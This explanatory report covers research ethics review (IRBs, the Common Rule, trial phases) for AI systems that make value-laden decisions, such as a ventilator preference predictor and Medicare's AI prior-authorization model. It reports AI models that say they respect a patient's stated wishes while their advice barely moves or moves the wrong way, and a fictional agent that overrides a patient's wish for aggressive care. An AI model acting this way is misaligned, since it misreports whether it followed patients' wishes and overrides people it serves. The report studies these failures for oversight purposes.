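# Research ethics review of trials in which AI systems make value-laden decisions for people

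## How research on people is reviewed before it starts

In research ethics review, a committee with no stake in the result examines a proposed study on people before it starts. In the United States this committee is called an institutional review board (IRB), and research covered by the federal rules may not begin until an IRB has approved it. Many other countries have research ethics committees that do the same work. The rules developed around drugs, medical devices and diagnostic tests, but researchers are now designing AI systems that make or steer decisions whose right answer depends on what the person concerned cares about. Trials of these systems would go to the same committees.

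Suppose a hospital submits a protocol, the written plan of a study, for its intensive care unit. The unit treats people who are unconscious after a severe brain injury and can breathe only with a ventilator. The doctors normally ask a relative, acting as the patient's surrogate, what the patient would have wanted. The researchers have built a preference predictor, software that uses a patient's records and past writings to estimate whether that patient would want to stay on the ventilator. They plan to enrol 200 patients. A computer will pick 100 at random, and the doctors of those patients will see the estimate before they and the family decide. For the other 100, doctors and families will decide as they do now. If the software changes any decisions, some patients will die who would otherwise have been kept alive on the ventilator, or some will be kept alive who would otherwise have died.

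The trial is imaginary. A board that received it would nonetheless have a settled procedure to follow, most of it about fifty years old.

### Why review exists

In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, began to record the course of untreated syphilis. It enrolled 600 Black men, 399 of whom had the disease. According to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the researchers did not obtain informed consent. They said they were treating the men for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments, and gave them free medical exams, meals and burial insurance. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it to the men. The study continued until 1972, when the Associated Press reported on it. An advisory panel then judged the study "ethically unjustified" because its results were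 meagre compared with the known risks to the men.

The panel also wanted Congress to create a permanent body with authority over at least all federally supported research on people. Its report led to hearings and then to a statute, as the Institute of Medicine recounts in *Preserving Public Trust* (2001). The statute, the U.S. Congress' *National Research Act* (1974), was more modest than the panel's proposal. It required institutions applying for federal health funds for research on people to show that they had their own "Institutional Review Board", which left the judging of individual studies largely to local committees. Congress also set up a temporary commission of eleven members, only five of them researchers in the field, to work out which ethical principles the committees should follow.

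The commission's 1979 statement, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes as *The Belmont Report*, contains three principles. Respect for persons requires treating people who can decide for themselves as autonomous and protecting those who cannot. Beneficence requires doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets its benefits. The commission's American example of injustice was Tuskegee, where researchers used poor rural Black men to study a disease that was not confined to them. Each principle has a practical counterpart: informed consent for respect, assessing risks and benefits for beneficence, and selecting subjects fairly for justice.

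The commissioners did not think the principles would settle every case. They gave the example of prisoners. Respect for persons seems to require letting prisoners volunteer like anyone else, but also protecting them from the pressures of prison that might make them volunteer. The patients in the ventilator trial raise a similar difficulty. They need protection because they can no longer decide, but they once had views about how they wanted to live and die, and the software's purpose is to respect those views.

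### What a board must find before it approves a study

The binding rules are in the Common Rule (45 CFR 46), a regulation that federal agencies share and apply to research on people that they conduct, support or regulate. Its influence, like that of the Belmont principles, reaches well beyond the United States, as McKee (2023) notes in *Human Participants in AI Research*. The current conditions for approval stand in section 46.111 of HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). In plain words, the board must find that:

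1. The researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, through sound design and, where appropriate, by relying on procedures that the subjects are undergoing anyway.
2. The risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits the subjects can expect and to the importance of the knowledge.
3. The selection of subjects is equitable.
4. The researchers will seek informed consent from each subject, or from a legally authorised representative (someone whom the law allows to consent on the subject's behalf), as far as the rule requires it.
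5. They will document the consent, unless the board has grounds to waive the paperwork.
6. Where appropriate, they will monitor the data as it comes in, to keep subjects safe.
7. Where appropriate, they will protect subjects' privacy and keep the data confidential.
8. Where subjects are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, as people with impaired decision-making capacity can be, the study includes additional safeguards.

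Under the second condition, a board should count only the risks and benefits that come from the research itself, not those of treatment the subjects would receive anyway. In the ventilator trial, the board should therefore leave out the dangers of the brain injury and the ventilator, and consider only the difference the estimate may make to what happens next.

Ethicists often use another list, from *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, 2000). Its seven requirements are drawn from the philosophies behind the major codes and declarations. Most of them closely resemble requirements in the Common Rule, but the list emphasizes value and scientific validity much more than the regulation does.

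| Requirement | What it demands | Nearest counterpart in the Common Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The study must be able to improve health or knowledge | No separate condition; the importance of the knowledge enters the weighing of risks |
| Scientific validity | The methods must be rigorous | Sound design, as a way to minimise risk |
| Fair subject selection | Scientific aims and the spread of risks and benefits, not vulnerability or privilege, decide who takes part | Equitable selection |
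| Favourable risk-benefit ratio | Benefits to participants and to society must outweigh the risks | Reasonable risks |
| Independent review | People without ties to the study must approve, amend or stop it | The IRB itself |
| Informed consent | Participants must understand the study and join voluntarily | Consent of the subject or a representative |
| Respect for enrolled subjects | Researchers must guard participants' privacy, let them withdraw and watch over their well-being | Privacy, data monitoring and the rules on consent |

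The three authors deny that informed consent is necessary for ethical research, yet they include it among seven requirements that they call jointly necessary and sufficient. The way the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, applies the list resolves most of this apparent contradiction. NIH's *Ethics in Clinical Research* lists exceptions to consent by the individual, including when a head injury has left an adult unconscious. A proxy then decides, usually by asking what the patient would have decided about taking part. In the ventilator trial, a relative would have to estimate whether the patient would have joined a study of software that estimates what the patient would have wanted.

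### Who sits on the board, and how closely it looks

An IRB has at least five members, from varied backgrounds. At least one must work mainly in science and at least one mainly outside it. At least one must have no affiliation with the institution, either personally or through close family. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. The board can invite outside specialists to advise on matters beyond its expertise, but they cannot vote. The board may approve a study, require changes or refuse approval. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researchers respond.

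Not every study goes before the whole board. HHS sets out three levels of scrutiny, which depend mostly on risk:

- **Exempt** research falls into one of several listed categories and escapes most of the Common Rule. Surveys that record no names are one example, and so are some uses of existing records. Another category covers "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless and painless, such as having consenting adults play an online game. For some exempt studies a board still carries out a limited review, mainly of privacy.
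- **Expedited** review is the work of the board's chair or of one or more experienced members. It is open to studies that appear on a list published by HHS and involve no more than minimal risk, meaning that the harm or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. The reviewer can approve the study or ask for changes but cannot reject it.
- **Full-board** review takes place at a meeting where a majority of the members are present, including at least one non-scientist. The study needs the votes of a majority of those present. The board then looks at it again at least once a year, with some exceptions, such as when only data analysis remains.

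Different parts of one project can fall under different levels. If the makers of the preference predictor began with an anonymous survey asking healthy adults which treatments they would accept after a brain injury, the survey would probably be exempt. The trial itself would very likely go to the full board, because it could affect whether someone stays on life support, and few people would consider that risk comparable to those of a routine examination.

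The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) gives boards seven questions for sorting protocols that involve AI. The center, which works on clinical trials policy, produced it with WCG, a company that runs review boards. Is the activity research? Does it involve human participants? Does the AI help to run the study, for instance by transcribing interviews, or is it the intervention under test? What information does the protocol contain about the algorithm's origin and validation? Has anyone analysed its risks? Does the study qualify for an exemption? Does it involve more than minimal risk? The answers determine which of the levels of review above applies, if any. The ventilator software would count as an intervention, a class in which the framework's examples include clinical decision-making, therapies and AI-enabled medical devices. At this stage, boards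 would therefore sort a system that predicts a patient's wishes the same way as one that adjusts a drug dose.

### Trial phases, equipoise and the device exemption

Three more ideas come from drug and device testing. The first is that drug trials are divided into phases. *Phases of an investigation*, in the US electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines three phases, and *Step 3*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), adds a fourth.

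- **Phase I** is the first use of a new drug in people, generally 20 to 80 of them, who may be patients or healthy volunteers. Researchers monitor them closely to learn how the body handles the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises.
- **Phase II** involves patients who have the disease, usually no more than several hundred. Its controlled studies test whether the drug works against that disease, and what its common short-term side effects are.
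- **Phase III** enrols from several hundred to several thousand people, once there is preliminary evidence that the drug works. It supplies the further evidence that regulators need to weigh benefits against risks, and that doctors need on the label.
- **Phase IV** follows approval. Researchers study several thousand patients while the FDA monitors the safety of the drug on the market.

Before Phase I, the developer must give the FDA data from animal studies, including toxicity data. After that, the number of people at risk grows only as the evidence does, and most drugs drop out. By the FDA's approximate figures, 70% of drugs pass from Phase I to Phase II, 33% from Phase II to Phase III, and 25 to 30% go beyond Phase III. So of 100 drugs that enter Phase I, about 23 reach Phase III and six or seven get past it.

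Clinical equipoise is unresolved disagreement in the expert community about which arm of a trial is better. Many ethicists hold that researchers may assign patients to treatments at random only while this disagreement lasts, since otherwise they would knowingly give some patients the worse option. In the ventilator trial, experts would have to disagree about whether patients do better when the doctors see the estimate.

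FDA's *Investigational Device Exemption (IDE)* defines the exemption as allowing an investigational medical device to be used in a clinical study to collect data on safety and effectiveness. According to FDA's *IDE Approval Process*, a study of a significant-risk device, such as a pacemaker, needs approval from both the FDA and an IRB before it begins, while a study of a nonsignificant-risk device, such as most daily-wear contact lenses, needs only the IRB's approval. Stanford IRB's *Medical Devices* warns against confusing nonsignificant risk with minimal risk. Some diagnostic devices need no exemption if, among other conditions, the test is noninvasive and doctors confirm its result with another, established procedure.

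That last proviso fits a device that detects something. The most direct attempt so far to apply the seven requirements to AI that works without a specialist's oversight also concerns such a device. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen experts, over two rounds of surveys and a meeting, to consider a test case of software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease in young people. Among other things, the panel recommended checking for bias before deployment, comparing the software with existing standards of care, and considering whether patients who screen positive can get treatment. Most of those who answered the first survey saw little difference between equipoise for this software and for other medical interventions.

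That view is reasonable for an eye-screening tool. An ophthalmologist can examine the same eye to check whether the software was right, and everyone involved would recognise a missed case as a harm. But a doctor cannot tell by examining an unconscious patient whether they would want to stay on a ventilator, and two patients with the same injury and prognosis may have wanted opposite things. This raises the question of whether a board can use rules made for interventions that act on the body, or detect disease in it, to judge a system that makes choices for someone.

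## What makes a decision value-laden, and what changes when a machine makes it

A decision is value-laden when two people who face the same facts can each be right to choose differently because they care about different things. The test is whether changing what the person cares about, while keeping the facts fixed, would change the right answer. It almost never would for a badly broken wrist, since nearly everyone wants to use the hand again, but it often would for a patient on a ventilator after a severe brain injury.

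### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two patients, Ruth and Daniel, have the same injury and the same prognosis. On the ventilator, each has a 30% chance of surviving with severe disability and a 70% chance of dying in intensive care. The alternative is comfort care, in which doctors withdraw the ventilator, treat any pain and let the patient die. Set the value of comfort care at 0 and the value of full health at 1. The treatment has a burden of 0.1, for the weeks of tubes, sedation and infections. What the ventilator offers over comfort care is then:

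(chance of survival × value of that survival) − burden

Ruth would want to go on living among her family even if she could do little for herself, and she values that survival at 0.8. Her result is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.14, so she should stay on the ventilator. Daniel dreads dependence and values the same survival at 0.2. His result is 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.04, so comfort care is better for him.

A more accurate prognosis would make the same choice right for Ruth and Daniel only if it changed the odds a good deal. If a new scan put the chance of survival at 40%, Ruth would gain 0.22 from staying on the ventilator and Daniel would still lose 0.02. Above 50% both should stay on the ventilator, and below 12.5% neither should. Whether a decision about the same treatment is value-laden can therefore depend on the prognosis.

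*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways decision analysts obtain a figure like Ruth's 0.8. In one, the standard gamble, a person chooses between living in the impaired state for certain and a gamble that gives full health with probability *p* and death otherwise. The interviewer varies *p* until the person has no preference, and that *p* is the value the person places on the impaired state. Ruth would accept a 20% risk of death to escape the disability, and Daniel would accept 80%. The interviewer's framing of the question can change the answers, and an unconscious patient cannot answer.

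Some people would refuse the gamble. For example, a patient who believes that life must be preserved whatever its quality has no such number. The fixed-facts test still works for that patient because it requires only that the right answer depend on the person's commitments, but software that stores values as numbers may not work as well.

A decision can also involve the values of several people. Yu and colleagues compare two boys who might receive growth hormone. One is eight, very short for his age, and has a mutation that disables the hormone's gene, so treating him is uncontroversial. The other is fourteen, at the tenth percentile for height, with a borderline hormone level and no known cause. His doctor may think that little or no extra height doesn't justify two years of daily injections, while the boy may want treatment even for two centimetres. The researchers had GPT-4, a language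 model from OpenAI, assess the risks and benefits from the standpoints of the doctor, the insurer and the parents, and its assessments differed.

### Detecting, advising, predicting and choosing

Software can play four different roles in a decision.

| Role | What the system produces | Who then decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | A finding about the body | Patient and doctor | Retinopathy screening |
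| Advising | A ranking or recommendation | Patient and doctor | Embryo selection |
| Predicting | An estimate of what this person would choose | Surrogate and doctor | Patient preference predictor |
| Choosing or acting | A decision, often already carried out | Nobody, unless someone intervenes | Prescription renewal; consumer agents that buy things and send email |

In fertility treatment, software ranks embryos from images to help decide which one to transfer to the womb. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection* concludes that the software should support embryologists and not decide on its own. Even as advice, a ranking can influence the choice. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Routine IVF Practice*, patients may feel pressured to accept a ranking whose limitations they do not fully understand.

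A preference predictor supports substituted judgment, the standard that a surrogate should choose as the patient would have chosen. *Meta-surrogate decision making and artificial intelligence* (Earp, 2022) discusses a proposal to predict patients' choices from their sociodemographic characteristics. The software in the ventilator trial is a personalised version, known as P4, that draws on the patient's own records and writings.

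Only the last row of the table contains delegated decisions, which a system makes or carries out in a person's place. In a Utah pilot, an AI system can evaluate clinical information and legally issue routine refills, as Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* explains.

Not every delegated decision is value-laden. Hardly anyone's values bear on the result when a consumer agent reorders printer paper, but the user's values do matter when the same agent answers an email from an estranged brother. The same kind of decision can also be value-laden for only some people. Most people on a stable dose of a blood pressure drug want the next packet. But a patient whose cholesterol drug causes muscle pain might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of a heart attack to avoid the pain, and for that patient an automatic renewal settles a question of values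 by default.

The same software can also move from one role to another without a change to its code. In the imaginary ventilator trial, doctors and families see the estimate and then decide, so the software predicts. Suppose the hospital later adopted a rule that staff withdraw the ventilator whenever the estimate falls below 20%, unless the family objects within a day. The software would then come close to choosing. For this reason, Sullivan (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, argues that autonomy belongs to the deployed system, including the people around it, and is not a permanent property of a model. To know which role it is reviewing, a board has to read the part of the protocol on what staff will do with the output.

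The phrase "autonomous AI" is little help here, because in the research-ethics literature it mostly means autonomous diagnosis. The expert panel that Nichol and colleagues convened used eye screening as its only test case. Youssef, Nichol and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials*, interviewed eleven investigators, all of whom worked on trials of the same kind of screening. The makers of LumineticsCore, the screening system in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, likewise call it autonomous because it makes the diagnosis without human oversight. The patient and an eye specialist still decide what to do about the diagnosis.

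In the interviews, some investigators asked whose values prevail when a system is designed, and one pointed out that patients may care most about spiritual matters that health research never measures. But the panel made its recommendations with screening in mind, and Sullivan cautions that they may not apply unchanged to treatment, triage or care management.

### How models handle questions of value

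Doctors' own values affect their advice. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compares doctors with language models on fifty clinical dilemmas written for the study, each with two medically reasonable options. One is whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or let the patient go. Twenty-five physicians answered every case once, and twelve models answered every case ten times.

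In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The median model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and models were no less consistent on the cases where physicians disagreed. Yet most models had priorities within the range found among the physicians.

Since each physician answered only once, an individual doctor might be just as consistent as a model. But a model can advise many more patients. A patient who dislikes one doctor's leanings can look for another doctor, and across a city the leanings of many doctors partly offset one another. If every hospital used the same model, every patient would get advice with the same leaning. Chandak and colleagues warn that one model deployed unchecked would amplify its particular values across patients. A board that compared the model with a single doctor would miss this effect.

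*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) ran something close to the fixed-facts test on AI models. It took two patient cases, one in cancer care and one in cardiology, and kept the medical facts constant while varying what the patient said they wanted, such as quality of life over length of life. Four models, all since superseded, rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was on a scale from 1 to 5. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0, so the patient would have received different advice depending on which model the clinic used.

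When the patient stated a preference, every model acknowledged it every time, but the ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. For one model, they moved in the expected direction in just 62.5% of the conditions where a direction was expected. The pilot was small, with only two cases, and the models scored their own advice. It also did not establish how far the ratings should have moved, and for a patient with chest discomfort, the facts may rightly outweigh the preference. Shifts in the wrong direction are harder to justify, and they make a statement in the output about respecting the patient's wishes poor evidence that the system followed them.

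### Diagnosis involves values too

Even detection, which has so far looked like the factual end of the scale, involves value judgments, according to what philosophers of science call the argument from inductive risk. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, observed that no evidence fully verifies a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

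Douglas (2000) extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* from the final verdict to earlier steps, such as choosing a method and classifying data. For any given test, she notes, fewer false negatives mean more false positives, so only a better test can reduce both.

Medical software that estimates the probability of a disease needs a threshold above which someone acts, and that threshold sets the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) explains that a threshold of 5% means accepting up to 19 false alarms for each true case, while one of 40% means accepting up to three false alarms for every two true cases. For ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. A woman with an estimated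 risk of 20% would have advanced surgery under the lowest threshold but not under the highest, so her decision is value-laden by the fixed-facts test.

A system that reports only a diagnosis can hide the trade-off. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient with chest discomfort whose most likely diagnosis, at 52%, is a harmless stomach complaint. Software that printed only that label would suggest a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. But the patient also has a 30% chance of having a heart problem, a blood clot in the lung or a tear in the aorta, and counting these raises the risk to about 5.6%. Whether that justifies more tests depends on their harms and costs and on what the patient wants, which the paper leaves to a separate analysis.

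Richard Jeffrey objected to the argument in 1956. He held that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave accepting or rejecting them to others. Rudner had already answered a similar objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 20%. Isaac Levi separated decisions about what to believe from decisions about how to act, and held that only decisions about how to act presuppose value judgments. Henschen argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Douglas and others have refuted neither Jeffrey's objection nor Levi's.

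Much of this dispute can stay open for clinical software. A program that shows a doctor a probability, such as "20%", does roughly what Jeffrey wanted. A program that prints "refer to a specialist" recommends an action, and on Levi's own view, decisions about how to act involve values.

A more promising reply is that diagnosis is value-laden, but that it matters when and where someone weighs the errors. The developers of a screening system can weigh them once, for all patients, in a document that anyone can read. LumineticsCore refers patients whose retinopathy reaches level 35 on a standard severity scale, or who have certain kinds of swelling at the centre of the retina. Patients at level 20 or below, without swelling, should be tested again in a year. A board can ask eye specialists whether those thresholds are sensible. It can also ask how many cases the system misses and how many healthy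 people it refers.

A system that decided for Ruth and Daniel would have no such line. It would have to set the balance at 0.8 for her and 0.2 for him, then set it again for the next patient. A protocol written before the patients arrived could not include those figures, so the board could examine only the method for setting them.

This reply has limits, because developers do not always publish their thresholds, and a published threshold can have a different effect when the software is used in a different clinic. Humpherys and Jones give an invented example from breast imaging, in which software rates a scan as 70% likely to be "probably benign" and 30% likely to be "suspicious". Those figures are correct for a clinic where the two categories occur in a ratio of 90 to 10. In a clinic where the ratio is 60 to 40, the correct figures for the same scan are 28% and 72%, and the estimated cancer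 risk rises from 2.5% to 4.6%.

Fixed thresholds can also serve patients badly. *Data over dialogue* (2025) criticizes them because a clinician may diagnose a disease as serious as cancer more readily, while the software's threshold stays fixed. A single threshold also applies equally to a woman who most fears a missed cancer and one who most fears needless surgery. Tailoring the decision to each woman might well be better medicine, but the board would have less to inspect in advance.

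Some delegated decisions involve no new weighing of values. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the renewals in its pilot as routine and guideline-based. If the software follows a published guideline, a board can inspect that guideline much as it would inspect a screening threshold.

### Making the values explicit

The designers of a system that weighs values person by person can at least record which values it uses. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes structured patient preference profiles. A profile would combine the patient's advance directives (written instructions for future care) with a survey of values and an optional questionnaire on ethical outlook. The agent would start from the profile and adjust to feedback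 as circumstances changed.

Bisson and colleagues' own fictional case shows why a profile may not be enough. A 67-year-old man with advanced pancreatic cancer has exhausted two lines of treatment and clearly wants aggressive care whatever the prognosis. The agent has his stated wishes but recommends palliative care, because a third treatment would be toxic and would barely extend his life. If this is a failure, it lies in how much weight the agent gives his wishes, and listing them in a profile does not fix that. Bisson and colleagues also want predefined conditions, such as an irreversible outcome, to trigger human intervention.

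Basu's pilot offers some evidence on the same point. He told GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning about treatment, and its recommendations became slightly less responsive to them. Making it score each treatment option against several criteria raised the share of shifts in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%. That increase reflects one condition out of eight, on a single case, and was not statistically significant.

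Another approach separates the values from the decision procedure. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) asked people to choose between pairs of outcomes of allocating donor hearts, instead of asking who should get a particular heart. About 40 such choices were enough to learn a person's utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much that person values them. A computer then searched for an allocation policy that scored well. The policy it found reached 95% of the best score possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for current US policy. Those percentages are calculated from the elicited values, so they cannot show that the values were the right ones. But a critic can dispute the values without disputing the optimisation, which is difficult with a language model that produces a recommendation in one step.

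A proposal led by Isaac Kohane, a physician at Harvard, would describe the AI system rather than profile the patient. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* outlines a "Values In the Model" label that would record how a system behaves on a library of test cases in which values matter. The label might show that a model's decisions match the preferences of most insurers and conflict with those of most patients. One label per model would probably not be enough, since in Basu's pilot GPT-5.2 rated its default advice a full point more aggressive in cardiology than in oncology. A label would also describe how a model's decisions compare with majority preferences, which Daniel might not share.

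In the workshops behind *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), participants watched a video about planning future care, read about resuscitation, and then entered their values, goals and trade-offs into a system called ACPAgent. The organisers asked them to treat this as training an AI that could later speak on their behalf. After each round, the system made a recommendation, and participants could respond to it before the next round. The system used only the latest round of answers, so participants who changed their minds could replace their earlier ones. Unconscious patients cannot correct the system in this way, so the feedback that Bisson and colleagues consider indispensable would have to come from someone else.

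## When testing such a system counts as research that must be reviewed

A board can examine a system's thresholds, or its method for learning what a patient cares about, only if somebody has to send the board a protocol. Under the Common Rule, researchers need approval only if four conditions hold:

1. A federal agency conducts, supports or regulates the work.
2. The work is research.
3. It involves human subjects.
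4. It does not fall into an exempt category.

A system that makes decisions for people can fail any of the four.

### What the definitions let through

The first condition leaves out much private research. If the makers of the ventilator software paid for the trial themselves and ran it in a private hospital, the Common Rule would not apply unless a federal agency regulated the software. Many hospitals, however, have a policy of sending all their studies on people to a review board.

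HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", so the purpose of the work matters more than the method. Michigan State University gives the example of students who use professional research methods to collect data from people for a class. They need board review only if the project is designed to produce generalizable knowledge.

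Product launches and quality improvement in hospitals usually do not require review because they are not designed to produce generalizable knowledge. A company releases a new version to sell its product, and a hospital changes its routines to help its own patients. Both may collect data methodically without trying to learn anything that applies elsewhere. But the regulation does not define "generalizable", so people can disagree about which projects qualify. For example, a company that learns how millions of customers react when software spends their money has learned something fairly general, even if it never publishes the findings.

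A living person is a human subject if an investigator studies information obtained by intervening or interacting with them, or obtains private information that identifies them. Manipulating someone's surroundings counts as intervention only if the investigator does it "for research purposes", so this definition also depends on purpose.

Whether the rule covers a study depends on what the researchers do, even when they describe the study as being about the algorithm and not about patients. If they ran the ventilator software only on old records that no longer identified anyone, the study would have no human subjects. The same would be true if they used only the records of patients who had died, even if those records were private. But if doctors see the estimates and the researchers record what happens to the patients, the patients are subjects. Their relatives become subjects too if the researchers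 interview them about the decision.

The private-information part of the definition can also cover low-risk work. In a silent trial, software runs on live cases but nobody treating the patients sees its outputs. Such a trial cannot alter anyone's care, yet it involves human subjects if the investigators use records that identify the patients. Someone must then check whether the trial is exempt.

### Agents that spend and write for their users

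In 2026, OpenAI and Meta released agents called Dots and Muse, which can spend money and write messages for their users. The Common Rule does not cover them because, as privately funded consumer products, they do not meet its first condition, even though millions of people have access to them.

In a hypothetical test of such an agent, a company randomly assigns half its users to a version that asks before any purchase over $20, and the other half to a version that asks only before purchases over $200. After a month it compares complaints, refunds and the number of people who stopped using the agent. Some users with the $200 limit will pay for things they did not want. The test is systematic, and the users fit most of the definition of human subjects, since the company interacts with them and studies the results. But the company is paying for the test and running it to choose a setting for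 its own product.

If a university ran the same comparison with a federal grant and meant the results to apply to agents in general, it would be doing research. The study would probably not qualify for the exemption for benign behavioral interventions, which must be brief and harmless. One example in the regulation is having people decide how to divide a nominal amount of cash they have received. A test in which an agent spends people's own money for a month is not brief and may not be harmless. The university would therefore need a board's approval, while the company would not, even though users would face the same risk. Consumer law protects the company's customers, but it does not require anyone outside the company to weigh the risks before the test begins.

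### Medicare's WISeR model

The Common Rule has a separate exemption, section 46.104(d)(5), for federal projects that study public benefit or service programs, including projects that change how people obtain benefits or how much a program pays. The agency only has to put the project on a public list before it starts. According to *Innovation Models*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), this exemption covers the agency's models and demonstration projects. CMS runs Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for older people.

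One of these models, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, began in six states on January 1, 2026, and is due to run until the end of 2031. According to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), a doctor can ask a private company whether Medicare is likely to pay for certain services, such as epidural steroid injections for pain, before providing them. If the doctor does not ask, the company can review the claim before Medicare pays it.

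The companies use AI and similar tools, which are allowed to approve a request without human involvement, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The companies apply Medicare's existing coverage rules, so in principle someone has already weighed the benefits of each service against its risks. The patient's values can still matter. Two people with the same pain may disagree about whether some months of relief justify an injection near the spine, but a patient who is refused coverage and cannot afford the injection has to go without it.

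Each company earns a percentage of the money its refusals save Medicare. As an example with invented prices, suppose 100 refusals stand and Medicare used to pay $4,000 per claim. The saving is $400,000. If Medicare's regular contractors already refused 3% of these claims, CMS would subtract 3%, leaving $388,000. With a 10% share, the company would receive $38,800. CMS takes the payment back if a doctor provides the service anyway and wins an appeal, and it pays less to companies that score badly on quality.

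WISeR looks like research under the Common Rule's definition. CMS describes it as a test, wanted services common enough to give the test statistical power, and plans an independent evaluation to help it decide whether to expand the model. But WISeR falls under the exemption, so ethics boards do not have to review it. Patients do not volunteer for it. Anyone in Original Medicare, the government-run version, who seeks a listed service in one of the six states is subject to the process.

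The first months went badly. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that between January and March 2026, CMS sent letters to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. Hanson also notes that sixteen Washington State hospitals surveyed in April said approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to finish in about two.

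The letters are among more than 800 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the government. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes them. An earlier batch included reports of harm to patients, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). But Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. Most of the failures they describe were administrative, and CMS challenged the companies over them within the first three months, in at least one case after complaints from providers. A board might have asked beforehand whether the companies could send letters on time, but it is less clear that the board would have spotted a faulty pattern of denials.

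In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. WISeR was still running in November 2026, under a temporary spending law that expires on December 11.

### A hospital that switches a tool on for everyone

Suppose a hospital buys the ventilator software and, hoping to reduce long disputes with families, uses it for all 200 patients who pass through the unit in a year instead of running a trial. A year later, two of its doctors compare the records with those from the year before and publish what they find.

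If the hospital meant only to improve its own care, switching the software on was not research, and the Common Rule did not require a board to approve it. The later comparison is research because the doctors designed it to inform others, but it is a study of records. HHS exempts such studies if, for example, the investigators record the information in a form that does not readily identify patients, never contact them and do not try to re-identify them. Another exemption covers certain uses of identifiable health information that federal privacy rules already regulate. Some of the 200 patients may already have died because of an estimate by the time anyone considers these exemptions.

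Whether the hospital's earlier decision counts as research depends on what the work was designed to do, so publishing does not turn it into research. Publication can still be evidence of that design. If the doctors had written their analysis plan before the software went live, the hospital would find it hard to argue that it was only improving care.

A randomised trial that showed doctors the software's estimates for only 100 of the 200 patients would plainly be research. With federal funding, a hospital would therefore need permission to run the trial but not to use the software for all 200 patients, even though the trial would expose fewer patients to the software and better show whether it helps.

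### When device law brings in a board

A privately funded test may still need board review if the software is a medical device. The FDA's definition of research, which Marshall University sets beside the HHS one, covers any experiment that involves one or more human subjects and a "test article", meaning a product that the FDA regulates. The definition applies regardless of who funds the test or whether it is meant to produce generalizable knowledge. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that the legal definition of a device includes software intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease.

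In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. CITI Program, which provides training in research ethics, describes the excluded software as informing a clinician's judgment without replacing or directing it. Software that lists treatment options typically qualifies for the exclusion if it meets the other conditions.

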